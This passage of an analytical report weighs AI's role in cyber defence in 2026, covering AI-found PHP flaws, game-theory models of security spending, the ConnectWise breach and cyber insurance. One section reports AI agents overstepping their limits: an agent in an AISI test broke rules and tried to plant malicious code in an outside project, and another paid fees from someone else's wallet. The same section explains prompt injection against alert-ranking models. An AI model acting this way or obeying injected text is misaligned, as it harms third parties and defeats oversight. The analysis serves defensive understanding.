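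The flaws had existed for more than a decade, but AI made it easier to show that they were dangerous. *The Unwanted Cybersecurity Awareness Month Gift* (Palmer, 2026) quotes researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, who put the chain of steps this required at the edge of what human researchers could manage and credited AI models with lowering that barrier. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes AI-assisted researchers building working exploits in two weeks from a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers.

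OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits the security firm Calif with using the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw under an OpenAI programme for open-source software. Wiz independently found that flaw and a second one. OpenAI then spent two months coordinating maintainers, researchers and security companies such as Cloudflare, which prepared protections before the flaws became public.

People still had to write the repairs. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors who give no verdict on a report until somebody has read it and tried to reproduce it. *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that consensus decisions and a shortage of specialists delayed work on one of the flaws for months. After the flaws' identifiers leaked, PHP brought its release forward to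 21 October, and everyone else had to prepare sooner.

Scribner reports that dozens of websites in the US, Britain and elsewhere went offline that day while their owners installed the fix, and that operators who had no time to install it were advised to take their sites down. Palmer adds that the sites of some government services and cybersecurity agencies were down for a while, and that the login page of the game *Final Fantasy XIV* was down for several hours.

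OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Scribner, however, attributes the sites going offline to a potential attack on the day of the release. As of 21 October, CISA had seen no exploitation. Five days later it added the flaws to its catalogue of those under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to repair their systems, according to *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'* (Lake, 2026). That sequence fits OpenAI's version better, since the first official confirmation of attacks came after the repair. But a catalogue entry doesn't date the first attack, and someone who had found such a flaw years ago would have had good reason to use it quietly, so earlier attacks can't be ruled out.

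The effects of releasing the repair are clearer, and worse for slow organisations. PHP's code is public, so attackers could find the flaw by comparing the repaired version with the old one, at a time when AI had made the rest of their work easier. Suppose that from the day of the release, attackers reach any given unrepaired site with a probability of 5% a day. A site that installs the repair after one day runs a 5% risk. After a week the risk is 30%, and after thirty days it is 79%. All three sites had the same help from the AI model that found the flaw and the volunteers who repaired it, so their risks differ only because of how quickly they installed the repair.

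An upstream fix protects an Abstainer as well as anyone else if the Abstainer installs it quickly, which takes no AI. The utility can turn on automatic updates for its web server, or pay a hosting company that installs them, and accept that a bad update will occasionally break the bill-payment page. It can't take that risk with pump controllers. The fix also covered only PHP versions 8.2 to 8.5, so owners of older versions had to upgrade first or find somebody to adapt it.

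A site owner who installed the 21 October release was still partly exposed for about a month. Two days after the release, another flaw became public, in the way PHP tracks the progress of file uploads. Almost four weeks later, on 19 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that a fix was about to arrive. PHP fixed seven critical flaws that same day, one of which existed because an October fix had been incomplete, according to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026).

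Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI has made old flaws easier to find and exploit, while defence has not sped up. He thinks this may be temporary, because AI could one day install updates by itself without interrupting a site. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for the earlier stages, drawn from the PHP episode, in which a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Under that plan, an Abstainer's safety in the first days depends partly on whether its hosting company is among those told early.

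### Proofs instead of patches

The day after the PHP release, Anthropic announced a different kind of upstream protection. With a partner called Theorem, it had used its model Claude to write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, the shared code that programmers use to build other software. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before it could complete a proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) compares this with the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years.

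A proof about software covers every input that its assumptions allow, whereas a test covers only the inputs that are tried. A checking program confirms each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Without proofs, software makers racing against attackers have to search their code again whenever a better model appears. If a proof shows that no input can cause a memory error, a better model will not find one, as long as the assumptions hold and the code stays the same.

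Those conditions limit the result. One of the proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, but it covers only inputs up to a set size and programs that run a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions at a time. PHP's memory-limit flaw appeared only when memory ran out at a bad moment, so a proof that assumed there was enough memory would have missed it. A proof about a library also cannot stop an intruder who has the contractor's password.

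The benefit to an Abstainer is still unusually good. Once a library has been proven free of certain memory errors, the utility only has to run the proven version, and it has no patches for those errors to install by a deadline.

### What an AI defender can do wrong

So far, AI used by other organisations has helped the Abstainer at every step. Running a model inside the utility's own network adds risks that reduce whatever benefit the utility gets from it.

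Prompt injection, the best known attack on language models, works because a model receives its instructions and the material it is examining as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The FBI warns of prompts hidden in emails, vendor invoices and customer tickets. An intruder might also put a sentence about an approved security test in the name of a new account, and a model that ranks alerts might then put the alert about that account at the bottom. A fixed rule that suspends accounts created at night would work the same whatever the account was called. Intruders can evade fixed rules too, but they have to change their behaviour to do it.

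The damage a hijacked tool can do depends on its permissions. Software that must be able to suspend any account or disconnect any machine needs authority over all of them. The FBI notes that attackers now take over service accounts and access tokens, the identities that programs use, because their activity blends into normal business. An AI defender with a permanent, powerful token is a very attractive target. The remedy is to apply the credentials row of the FBI's table to the defender itself. If its token can suspend logins but cannot create them, read files or control the pumps, someone who steals it can disrupt work but cannot take over the network.

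A model may also overstep when no attacker is involved. Lake recounts two cases from 2026. In a test by AISI, a Claude Mythos 5 agent got stuck on a challenge, broke the rules and tried to plant malicious code in an outside software project. An OpenAI research agent that had to cover transaction fees for a coding task paid them from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet. The coins were nearly worthless because they belonged to a test network. Neither agent was doing defensive work, but defensive agents also meet obstacles and usually have more authority. US agencies have published ten voluntary practices for incidents with rogue AI agents, which Townsend (2026) summarises in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

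False alarms are a less dramatic problem but a more certain one. Suppose the utility's systems record 10,000 logins a month and one of them is an intruder's. Because innocent logins are so much more common, a detector that catches 99% of intruders and wrongly flags one innocent login in a thousand will flag about ten innocent logins for every intruder's. If the software acts by itself, about ten employees or contractors lose access for each intruder it stops. Fixed rules have the same problem, but a technician can read the rule that misfired and correct it that afternoon, whereas with a learned model she may find nothing to correct.

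AI testing can also do damage. The agent that attacked PortSwigger's shop sent about 260 requests a second, which could take down a small live website, and old industrial controllers sometimes freeze under much gentler scanning. PortSwigger puts the limits on its agent outside the model. The model plans the attack but can act only through tools that follow fixed rules and block any target the customer hasn't listed. The company told Hinton that every action in its testing had stayed within those limits, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product. The design is sound and would suit a defensive tool just as well, but it relies on the customer to write the list correctly.

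The utility can include all this in its calculation. AI defence that cuts the annual risk of a $4 million intrusion from 5% to 3% saves an average of $80,000 a year. If it also adds a 0.5% chance of an equally costly hijacking ($20,000) and causes twenty false cut-offs at $1,000 each ($20,000), the net gain is $40,000 a year, before the price of the software.

If the technicians do the FBI's non-AI work first and bring the risk down to 2%, the same tool still removes two fifths of the risk, but this saves only $32,000 a year. The tool also brings $40,000 of hazards, so the utility is better off without it. If attacks then become three times as frequent, the remaining risk rises to 6%, the tool saves $96,000 a year, and it is worth having again. However, attackers would presumably also try to hijack the tool three times as often, which would raise the hazards to $80,000 and leave a gain of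 $16,000.

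## How one organisation's choice changes the choices of others

Those calculations treat the number of attacks as fixed, but it depends partly on what other organisations do. The standard models of attack displacement and of interdependent security both describe this dependence, but they differ on whether a group gains when all its members adopt AI.

### A hundred organisations and one attacker

*Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) analyses attack displacement among any number of organisations. In its simplest version, each organisation has one target, which it values at v, and full protection costs c. A single attacker looks at everyone's defences and hits the least protected target, choosing at random if several tie. Protection stops every attack while it is active, and an organisation can buy it for part of the time at part of the cost, for example by running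 AI monitoring on randomly chosen nights. The attacker knows how many nights each organisation covers but not which ones.

Suppose there are 100 organisations, v is $1,000,000 and c is $50,000. If none of them buys protection, the attacker hits one at random, so each expects to lose $10,000. If one organisation then spends $500 to cover 1% of its nights, the attacker will certainly hit one of the less protected others, so the $500 removes an expected loss of $10,000. Once the other 99 do the same, covering 2% of nights is better than covering 1%, and coverage keeps rising until everyone has bought full protection.

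The process stops when everyone is fully protected, because nobody can then gain by cutting back. An organisation that dropped its protection would be the only weak target and would lose $1 million for certain. Lou and colleagues prove that everyone protecting fully is the only Nash equilibrium, and that it exists whenever v is at least as large as c. In the example, the group spends $5 million a year to avoid a loss of $1 million, so it would be better off if nobody bought protection.

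A group of n organisations spends nc/v times the loss it avoids, which is five times here and ten times for a group twice as large. A more general version of the model gives a ratio that levels off as the group grows, but this is mainly because it also counts the value of the organisations that nobody attacks, and the $4 million of waste remains.

In this model, universal abstention doesn't last because organisations can buy protection in small steps. If AI defence were all or nothing, the first adopter would have to pay $50,000 to avoid an expected loss of $10,000, so it wouldn't adopt. But each Abstainer's expected loss rises as others adopt. It reaches $50,000, the full price of protection, when 20 Abstainers remain, and with fewer than 20, each does better by adopting. If something such as a new rule for one industry pushed 81 organisations into adopting, the other 19 would follow without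 any further push.

### A breach that travels between partners

The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal set out the rival model in their 2003 paper *Interdependent Security*, with airline baggage as one example. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags but cannot practically check every bag that arrives from another airline, so a bomb that a careless airline lets through may blow up a careful airline's plane.

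*Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) restates the model with an explicit cost function. An unprotected organisation has a probability p of suffering a loss L directly. An unprotected partner passes the same loss on to the organisation with probability q. Protection costs c and stops all direct losses, but not losses that arrive through the partner.

If the partner is protected, an organisation without protection expects to lose pL, so protection is worthwhile when its cost c is below pL. If the partner is unprotected, the organisation suffers the loss through the partner with probability q whether or not it protects itself. Its own protection helps only in the remaining cases, so the threshold falls to p(1−q)L and the organisation has less reason to protect itself.

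With p at 0.2, q at 0.5 and L at $1,000,000, the two thresholds are $200,000 and $100,000. At a price of $150,000, the organisation's expected yearly costs are as follows.

| | Partner adopts | Partner abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation adopts | $150,000 | $650,000 |
| Organisation abstains | $200,000 | $600,000 |

Each organisation's cheaper option is to do what its partner does, so the outcome is stable both when the two adopt and when neither does. Each organisation's cost is $150,000 if both adopt and $600,000 if neither does. Two Abstainers can stay stuck in the worse outcome even though both know about the better one, because whichever adopts first pays an extra $50,000.

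This trap covers a narrower range of prices when q is smaller, and 0.5 is very high for one partner. With q at 0.05 the thresholds are $200,000 and $190,000, so at almost any price each organisation's best choice is the same whatever the other does. But an organisation may have many partners. If it has 20 unprotected partners, each with a 5% chance of passing on a loss, it has a 64% chance of receiving at least one, and protection is worth buying only below about $72,000. At $150,000, protection pays once no more than five of the 20 are still abstaining. In a group of 21 organisations that all depend on one another, if a regulator or a large customer persuaded 15 to adopt, the other six could therefore follow on their own.

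The model's harshest assumption is that an organisation's protection does nothing against trouble from a partner. Chan and colleagues relax it, since network security measures may well catch some of that trouble. In the example, if AI defence blocks more than a tenth of the losses arriving through the partner, adopting is cheaper even when the partner abstains, so the outcome where neither adopts is no longer stable. If it blocks half, the organisation saves $200,000 by adopting when its partner abstains but $50,000 when its partner adopts, so the partner's adoption now weakens the incentive to adopt instead of strengthening it. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, finds the same reversal in large networks, where each organisation's investment makes everyone safer but can weaken the others' incentive to invest.

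### Who would press the board

| | Attack displacement | Interdependent security |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of an Abstainer on others | Draws attacks away from them | Exposes them to its own breaches |
| Effect of an adopter on Abstainers | Sends attacks towards them | Removes one route into them |
| Who has a reason to press an Abstainer | Nobody except the Abstainer | Its partners |
| Group's spending if everyone decides alone | Too high | Too low |
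| Policy that helps | Discouraging purchases that only divert attacks | Requiring or subsidising adoption until the rest follow |

The third row is the easiest to check against experience. Neighbouring utilities that share only potential attackers with the imagined utility should be content for its board to refuse AI, but a contractor with a login to its systems should not. If the pressure on a board comes mostly from customers and suppliers, through contract clauses and security questionnaires, that is a sign of interdependence. Fear of being the last easy target suggests displacement.

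Most organisations are in both situations at once. Lou and colleagues test a further model with both effects on artificial networks and real power grids. When the connections between targets are weak, dividing a system among more independent defenders makes them overspend more. When the connections are strong, moderate division produces serious underspending, while extreme division can produce a result close to the best for the group, presumably because the two errors roughly cancel. A rule requiring every water utility to buy AI defence could therefore be wasteful for utilities whose computers are isolated from everyone else's and sensible for those that share a contractor.

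Chan and colleagues also replace accidents with an attacker who wants to cause the most total damage, including damage that spreads from the first victim. Such an attacker prefers unprotected organisations with many connections. The contractor may be small and have little worth stealing, but its logins to dozens of utilities make it an attractive first target.

### When attackers can try everyone

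Displacement depends on the attacker having limited capacity. In the example with 100 organisations, the attacker makes one attack a year, so one organisation's protection only changes who is attacked. If the attacker can make five, the group loses $5 million without protection, which is what protecting everyone costs. If it can attack all 100, the same $5 million prevents $100 million of losses, and one organisation's purchase no longer diverts attacks to others. AI agents that reduce the human work in an intrusion bring attackers closer to that capacity. As attackers get faster, protection that used to cost the group more than it saved can become worthwhile, even if the product hasn't changed.

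Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, researchers at Microsoft, studied attackers of this second kind in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They wanted to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although many have weak passwords and careless habits. They argued that someone who attacks in bulk has to make money on average, so an insecure habit can be harmless for years if exploiting it on a large scale is unprofitable. For example, a pet's name will occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's pets costs more than those accounts would bring in.

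Many Abstainers have probably enjoyed the same protection without knowing it. How much of it survives depends on the price of an attempt. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) derives from its model's payoffs that attacking a defended target becomes unprofitable once the defence's success rate exceeds one minus the attack's cost divided by its benefit. If breaking into the utility is worth $20,000 on average, as estimated earlier, and each attempt costs $5,000, a defence that stops three attempts in four is good enough. At $168 an attempt, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on AISI's hardened network, the defence has to stop 99.2%.

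Adoption by some organisations can also protect Abstainers from bulk attacks, an effect that neither model includes. Suppose a gang works through a long list of organisations without knowing which have AI defence, and breaks into 40% of the Abstainers it tries and none of the adopters. If each attempt costs $5,000, it needs a 25% success rate to break even, so it gives up once more than 37.5% of the organisations have adopted, and the remaining Abstainers are safe from it too. If each attempt costs $168, it needs a success rate of only 0.84% and keeps going until nearly 98% have adopted. Cheaper attacks therefore remove most of the protection that adopters give Abstainers.

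Some displacement remains even then, because people still have to negotiate with victims and move the money. A gang that breaks into 500 organisations in a weekend may be able to extort only 20 of them, and it will pick the ones it expects to pay best. The attacker in Bono's *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) similarly chooses the target with the highest expected value, which is the chance of success multiplied by the prize. A 2% chance at a bank worth $5 million has an expected value of $100,000, while a 50% chance at a utility worth $20,000 has an expected value of $10,000. The gang would therefore choose the bank even though the utility is weaker, and a neighbour's purchase of AI defence matters to the utility only if the neighbour was about equally attractive. A state that wants to disrupt the water supply values the same utility quite differently.

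### Trackers that thieves cannot see

Evidence from car theft supports the idea that adopters can protect everyone else. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied Lojack, a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car, in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998). When the owner reports a theft, the police switch on the transmitter and follow its signal. Nothing on the outside shows which cars have one.

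After Lojack became available, car theft fell sharply in central cities and more modestly elsewhere in the same states, while other crimes hardly changed. Buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit. Most of the rest went to other car owners, because thieves could not tell which cars had the device. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of an additional device was as much as 15 times its cost. A steering-wheel lock that is visible through the window probably does much less for other owners, because a thief who sees it can steal a different car.

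AI defence is somewhere in between. An outsider often cannot tell whether a model is reading an organisation's logs, but intruders who are already inside can look, as some ARTEX users did. When an attempt costs a few hundred dollars, an attacker can simply try and find out. The car trackers' signal also led the police to the thief, an advantage that is hard to copy because a water utility's alert will rarely lead anyone to a gang abroad. AI defence should still bring some of the benefit that Ayres and Levitt found, but less of it, and organisations can increase their share by not advertising which security products they use.

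### ConnectWise

In October 2026 a breach at ConnectWise gave attackers a route towards thousands of other organisations. ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, firms that run other organisations' computers for them. One of its products, Cloud Backup, has its own access to the customer's Microsoft 365 tenant, the part of Microsoft's cloud that holds one organisation's accounts and files. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the breach to Storm-0940, the company's name for a hacking group aligned with the Chinese state.

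The group took over the identities of several ConnectWise cloud applications and used them to get into customers' tenants. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that the group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, at 2,900 attempts a minute. In several customers' systems, Microsoft found signs that the attackers had then explored the network, added credentials to keep access, and changed groups and privileged roles.

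The number of customers harmed is uncertain, and an attempted break-in is different from a successful one. Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) has the highest count in its headline. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to Microsoft, most of the targeting in the group's wider campaign failed, though the group got lasting privileged access at many organisations.

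The breach also disrupted customers whose systems the attackers never entered. ConnectWise took Cloud Backup and other services offline after it found the unauthorised access on 17 October. *ConnectWise CTO* (Kovar, 2026) dates the full return of Cloud Backup to 28 October, so customers went without it for about eleven days, although their existing archives were intact. *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026) describes a provider in Yonkers, New York, whose staff stopped their other work on 16 October and spent several hours establishing that the breach had not reached them or their clients. Hundreds of firms probably lost a similar amount of time, which ConnectWise's own losses do not include.

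This closely matches Kunreuther and Heal's model. The customers had not been careless in any way that mattered, because the stolen identities already had permission to enter, and at login they looked like a trusted application doing its nightly work. The relaxed version of the model fits better still, since the intruders' next steps were visible inside each customer's tenant. The FBI advises organisations to watch for new credentials and new administrators, which ordinary automation can do. An Abstainer with such an alarm could have blocked part of the harm from its supplier.

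The ConnectWise case shows that an Abstainer can do its partners great harm when it is a supplier with standing access to thousands of customers, and that AI speeds up the stage at which the breach spreads. It doesn't show how much AI defence at ConnectWise would have changed, so it can't be used to measure that harm. In a notice reprinted by JC Post, the FBI warns that AI agents can systematically map which organisations trust one another, then break into a weak supplier to reach a larger network. Attackers used to need patient research to find, for example, a contractor with logins to dozens of utilities.

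### The adopter as the way in

Both models assume that adopting AI makes an organisation safer for its partners, but in a case from March 2026 it had the opposite effect. Attackers released a compromised version of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that lets programs use many AI models through one interface, and it was available for 40 minutes. Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, installed it and later reported a breach, according to Hinton (2026), in *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws*. Mercor's customers had not chosen LiteLLM, and an Abstainer among them would have been just as exposed.

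LiteLLM isn't a security product, so the case concerns AI adoption in general. But security tools need wide access to the systems they protect, and AI security suppliers depend on the same kinds of shared components. Hinton also reports that Black Kite, a firm that sells security ratings, scanned 18,160 AI suppliers and found signs of a critical unpatched flaw at 34.2% of them. Nearly half of the suppliers with a known headcount have ten or fewer employees, so a small utility may buy its AI tool from a firm whose IT department is about the same size as its own.

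Black Kite's percentage is probably too high. The scan matched software versions against lists of known flaws, but a supplier can fix a flaw without changing the version number. For one flaw, which lets attackers knock web servers offline, Black Kite also tested the suppliers. Of the 2,902 it had flagged by version, it confirmed 963 as exposed, cleared 1,059 and could not check the other 880. If other flaws behave similarly, about half of the flags are false alarms. Many suppliers would still be exposed, but the scan has no comparison group of ordinary software companies, so it cannot show whether AI suppliers are more exposed than they are.

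The Kunreuther and Heal example can include this risk if an adopter, whose AI supplier may be breached, also passes on a loss with some probability. If that probability is 10%, two adopters each expect to pay $250,000 a year instead of $150,000, which is still far less than the $600,000 that two Abstainers each pay. Above 25%, adopting costs an organisation more than abstaining even when its partner adopts, so the outcome in which both adopt is no longer stable. The probability for real suppliers is presumably well below 25% in most years. A partner who presses the utility to adopt should still ask which supplier it would use, because a badly run one removes part of the safety that the partner wants.

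### Whether evidence from one place helps in another

Bono's paper presents a theoretical model of an arms race in which attackers and defenders both buy AI. Its main idea, the adversarial discount, is that an attacker's AI both strengthens attacks against everyone and weakens whatever defences the target has deployed, for instance by learning to evade a detector. The second effect depends on there being defences to weaken, so the more a defender invests, the more an attacker gains from investing too.

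The model condenses the contest into a ratio, R. It compares how much the attacker's next unit of AI raises the chance of a breach with how much the defender's next unit lowers it. Below 1, the defender's unit does more. At the start of the race, before either side has invested:

R = αN^ρ / (δs(1 + γ(N − 1)))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | How much the attacker's first unit of AI strengthens an attack | 1 |
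| δ | How effective the defender's AI is before attackers adapt to it | 1 |
| s | How much evidence of attacks the defender can process | 2 |
| N | Number of surfaces, meaning places where an attacker can try to get in | 1 or 10 |
| ρ | How thinly the defender's attention spreads as surfaces multiply, from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| γ | How far evidence from one surface helps on the others, from 0 to 1 | varies |

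A defender with one surface has a ratio of 1/2, so defence has the advantage. With ten surfaces and no connection between them (γ = 0), the ratio is 10/2, or 5, because the defender has to divide the same attention ten ways. If evidence from each surface helps fully on all the others (γ = 1), the ratio is 10/(2 × 10), or 1/2 again, whatever the number of surfaces. Partial help also lowers the ratio considerably, to about 1.8 at γ = 0.2 and below 1 once γ passes 0.44.

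For the utility, the surfaces might be its email, the billing site, the remote logins and the controllers at its pumping stations. An odd login to a mailbox or an odd connection to a pump is easy to dismiss alone, but the two together are a good reason to wake someone up. The two technicians cannot watch everything, so their ρ is close to 1. The result depends heavily on that assumption. If software reads the logs and watching an additional surface takes almost no extra effort, ρ is close to 0, and the ratio with ten surfaces is 1/2 even when γ is 0. The technology that creates the arms race may therefore also remove the problem that connecting the evidence is meant to solve.

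R also gets worse as the race goes on. If one unit of attacker AI halves the effectiveness of a defence, the single-surface ratio in the example rises from 0.5 to 1 by the time the defender has deployed a quarter of a unit. Half of that rise comes from ordinary diminishing returns and half from the attacker's new opportunity to wear the defence down. An Abstainer has no such defence to wear down, but this doesn't help it, because the attacker's AI is still stronger against it in the first way.

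Bono derives these ratios from the model, along with two results about where the race ends. Under stated conditions, there is at most one outcome in which both sides invest, and if the equilibrium is unique, the race settles there from any starting point. A further result is that a defender who connects evidence well enough will push attackers back to simpler attacks, but this requires much stronger assumptions. One is that complex attacks are worthwhile when the defender connects no evidence and not worthwhile when it connects all of it, so a crossing point in between is unsurprising.

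Bono argues for two claims about groups of organisations but, as he acknowledges, does not prove them. The first is that organisations overspend on private defence because each tries to send the attacker elsewhere. Lou and colleagues prove a version of this for an attacker who can make only one attack, but the effect weakens when attackers can try everyone. The second is that organisations underspend on signal sharing, which means pooling evidence of attacks so that each can detect what others have seen. Bono's formal result concerns one defender's own surfaces, and he extends it to separate organisations by analogy.

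The analogy is reasonable because pooled evidence is a public good, which helps everybody whether or not they contributed. Suppose sharing evidence cost each of 100 organisations $10,000 a year in staff time and legal review, and each contribution were worth $500 to every member. One contribution would bring the group $50,000 but the contributor only $500, so nobody would contribute. If everyone did, each would be $40,000 better off.

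The paper doesn't name Bono's employer, but a James Bono co-wrote Microsoft's 2023 trial of its security assistant and its 2024 study of organisations that adopted it. If this is the same person, he has worked on research for a company that sells security tools and sees evidence from a vast number of customers, and his argument favours companies in that position. That doesn't affect whether the algebra is correct. But the step from "connecting evidence matters" to "large platforms should connect it" is argued rather than proved, so readers have good reason to want a second opinion on it.

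In the ConnectWise breach, the intruders' agents entered one customer after another from the same range of internet addresses, so the first customer to notice could in principle have warned all the others. Bono points out that signal sharing cannot prevent a compromise that spreads automatically from a supplier, and can only help to catch what the attacker does afterwards. At 2,900 attempts a minute, a warning that people passed around by email would have arrived after the first sign-ins, though possibly before the intruders had added their own credentials.

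An Abstainer could have used such a warning as well as anyone, because blocking a range of addresses takes only a fixed rule. A public service that pools signals could send that rule out automatically. If the utility keeps good logs, its record of a failed sign-in from those addresses is also as useful to the other customers as a record from an organisation that uses AI heavily.

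## How insurers, customers, courts and regulators turn the gap into an obligation

An Abstainer's weakness can cost other people money without costing its board anything. An insurer can change that by raising the price of cover or withholding it, a customer by ending a contract, a court by awarding damages, and a regulator by imposing a fine. As of early December 2026, none of these appears to require AI defence by name as a general rule. They have made other security measures compulsory, though, and login security shows how this happens.

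### How a second login step became a condition of cover

Multi-factor login means proving identity with something besides a password, such as a code or a physical key. Security specialists recommended it for years, and most organisations that ignored them came to no serious harm. Then ransomware claims surged. According to the ratings agency Fitch, US insurers' claims and related legal costs on stand-alone cyber policies rose to 73% of premiums in 2020, from an average of 42% over the previous five years.

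Insurers responded in 2021 by raising prices, lowering coverage limits and making applications stricter. Many stopped covering organisations without multi-factor login on email, remote access and administrator accounts. Many also demanded endpoint monitoring, software that watches each machine for suspicious behaviour and can isolate it. Ransomware gangs often got in with a stolen password and then spent days moving between machines, so insurers could link both requirements to claims they had just paid.

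Insurers could also hold applicants to their answers. International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer, told the insurer Travelers that it used multi-factor login, and then suffered a ransomware attack in 2022. Travelers sued, alleging that the company used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy as though it had never existed, which left the company to cover its own losses from the attack.

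The broker Marsh found that by 2025, 90% to 100% of applicants in almost every group said they used multi-factor login, and concluded that a yes no longer separates good risks from bad ones, according to Hinton (2026), in *Insurers Made MFA Standard. Now They Need To Ask Which Kind*. Travelers described a manufacturer that required multi-factor login on every account and still lost £150,000, because it accepted text-message codes and an attacker intercepted the login. A policy paper that Yubico, a maker of security keys, helped to produce recommends that insurers ask which method an applicant uses and on which accounts. Only 14% of organisations use the kind that resists phishing.

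An organisation that satisfied its insurer in 2021 may therefore fail the 2026 version of the same question. If insurers ever ask "Do you use AI to detect intrusions?", nearly every applicant will soon be able to say yes, and insurers will then ask harder questions about which model the applicant uses and what it may do without human involvement.

Insurers now have more customers to put such questions to, but they may have less power over each one. US cyber insurance business has nearly tripled since 2020, according to *Large businesses' cybersecurity insurance claims are now less frequent but more expensive* (Geller, 2026). *Cyber rates are falling but insurers are asking harder questions* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that prices are falling even as underwriters ask for documents that prove an applicant's controls work. When insurers compete for business, an applicant turned away by one can more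 easily find another.

### What insurers ask about AI

Insurers already require AI defence in a weak sense. Endpoint monitoring, a condition of cover that dates from 2021, usually includes some machine learning, so an organisation whose board rejects all machine learning may fail to meet that condition.

For the newer tools that read logs and act on them, the evidence points to questions and some rewards. FinTech Global's *Why autonomous AI could void your cyber insurance in 2026* reports the consultancy ACA Group's claim that some insurers give discounts to firms that use AI for detection and defence. This is only one consultancy's account of the market, and a discount still leaves customers free not to use AI. PortSwigger, whose AI agents test customers' applications for weaknesses, told Hinton that, as far as it knew, the insurance question had not come up yet.

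Insurers now also ask applicants for rules on AI use, lists of their AI systems and procedures for assessing the risk of each, Jeremiah Sahlberg of the security consultancy Tevora says in Hinton (2026), *Security Leaders Say AI Innovation Comes First. Insurers Are Asking Questions*. An Abstainer has little to declare, but it should still check before answering "none", because a wrong answer can be costly, as the Travelers case shows. Sahlberg warns that suppliers add AI features to products after a customer has approved them, and that employees use personal AI accounts at work.

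Insurers can also assess an Abstainer without asking it anything. Hinton reports that some use Black Kite's external scans to decide whether to offer cover, even though Black Kite calls each flag a potential exposure. Tom Draper of Coalition told S&P Global that if attackers use advanced scanning, insurers need to do the same when they select customers. A utility that refuses AI may then have to satisfy an insurer that uses it, and its premium could rise because of a configuration mistake that nobody would have noticed in 2023.

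Whether insurers go further probably depends on the claims they receive. In 2021 they could trace large losses to a missing control, but they can't yet trace losses to a lack of AI defence. The insurer Resilience found that phishing, social engineering and transfer fraud made up 85.3% of its losses in the first half of 2026, up from 17.7% two years earlier. Attackers use AI to write better lures, but having a second person check each change of bank details stops many of these frauds without AI. An insurer that wanted to cut its losses in 2026 would do better to require payment checks than to require an AI that reads logs.

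The ARTEX intrusions may change that. On 5 December the FBI published 102 internet addresses that attackers had used. *Hours To Break In, Months To Blocklist* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Arkose Labs, a security vendor, matched them to sessions at its customers going back to 1 October. An applicant that relies on published lists of bad addresses would have blocked these about two months late. Arkose benefits from this conclusion because it sells an alternative to such lists, but the dates support it reasonably well. If insurers saw many such claims, they would have the same reason to demand faster detection as they once had to demand multi-factor login.

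### Insurers that exclude AI

Insurers also discourage AI. For *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND read the policy documents that insurers file with American state regulators and sorted the insurers into three groups. Hinton (2026) describes these groups in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*.

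Some insurers exclude AI losses. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code. The body that writes these clauses supplies standard forms for more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the new exclusions. The insurer Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for specialty policies, which extends even to a company's AI training for employees and its public statements about AI.

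A second group of insurers expressly covers some AI losses. Munich Re insures against models that underperform or invent facts, and Coalition covers AI-related failures of computer security. Most insurers belong to a third group, whose policies neither expressly cover nor exclude AI losses. RAND identified this group by elimination and concluded that this silence leaves cover possible but makes disputes more likely.

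Phillips (2026) writes in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* that more than 60 US property and casualty insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though some have not put them into use. He argues that some wordings could let an insurer reject a claim because an AI tool was involved, even if human error was the main cause of the loss. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) also find in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that existing policies carry most of the risk from AI agents without mentioning it, and that exclusions are growing. This support is only partly independent, since Romanosky is one of the paper's many co-authors and Trout works for a company that insures AI.

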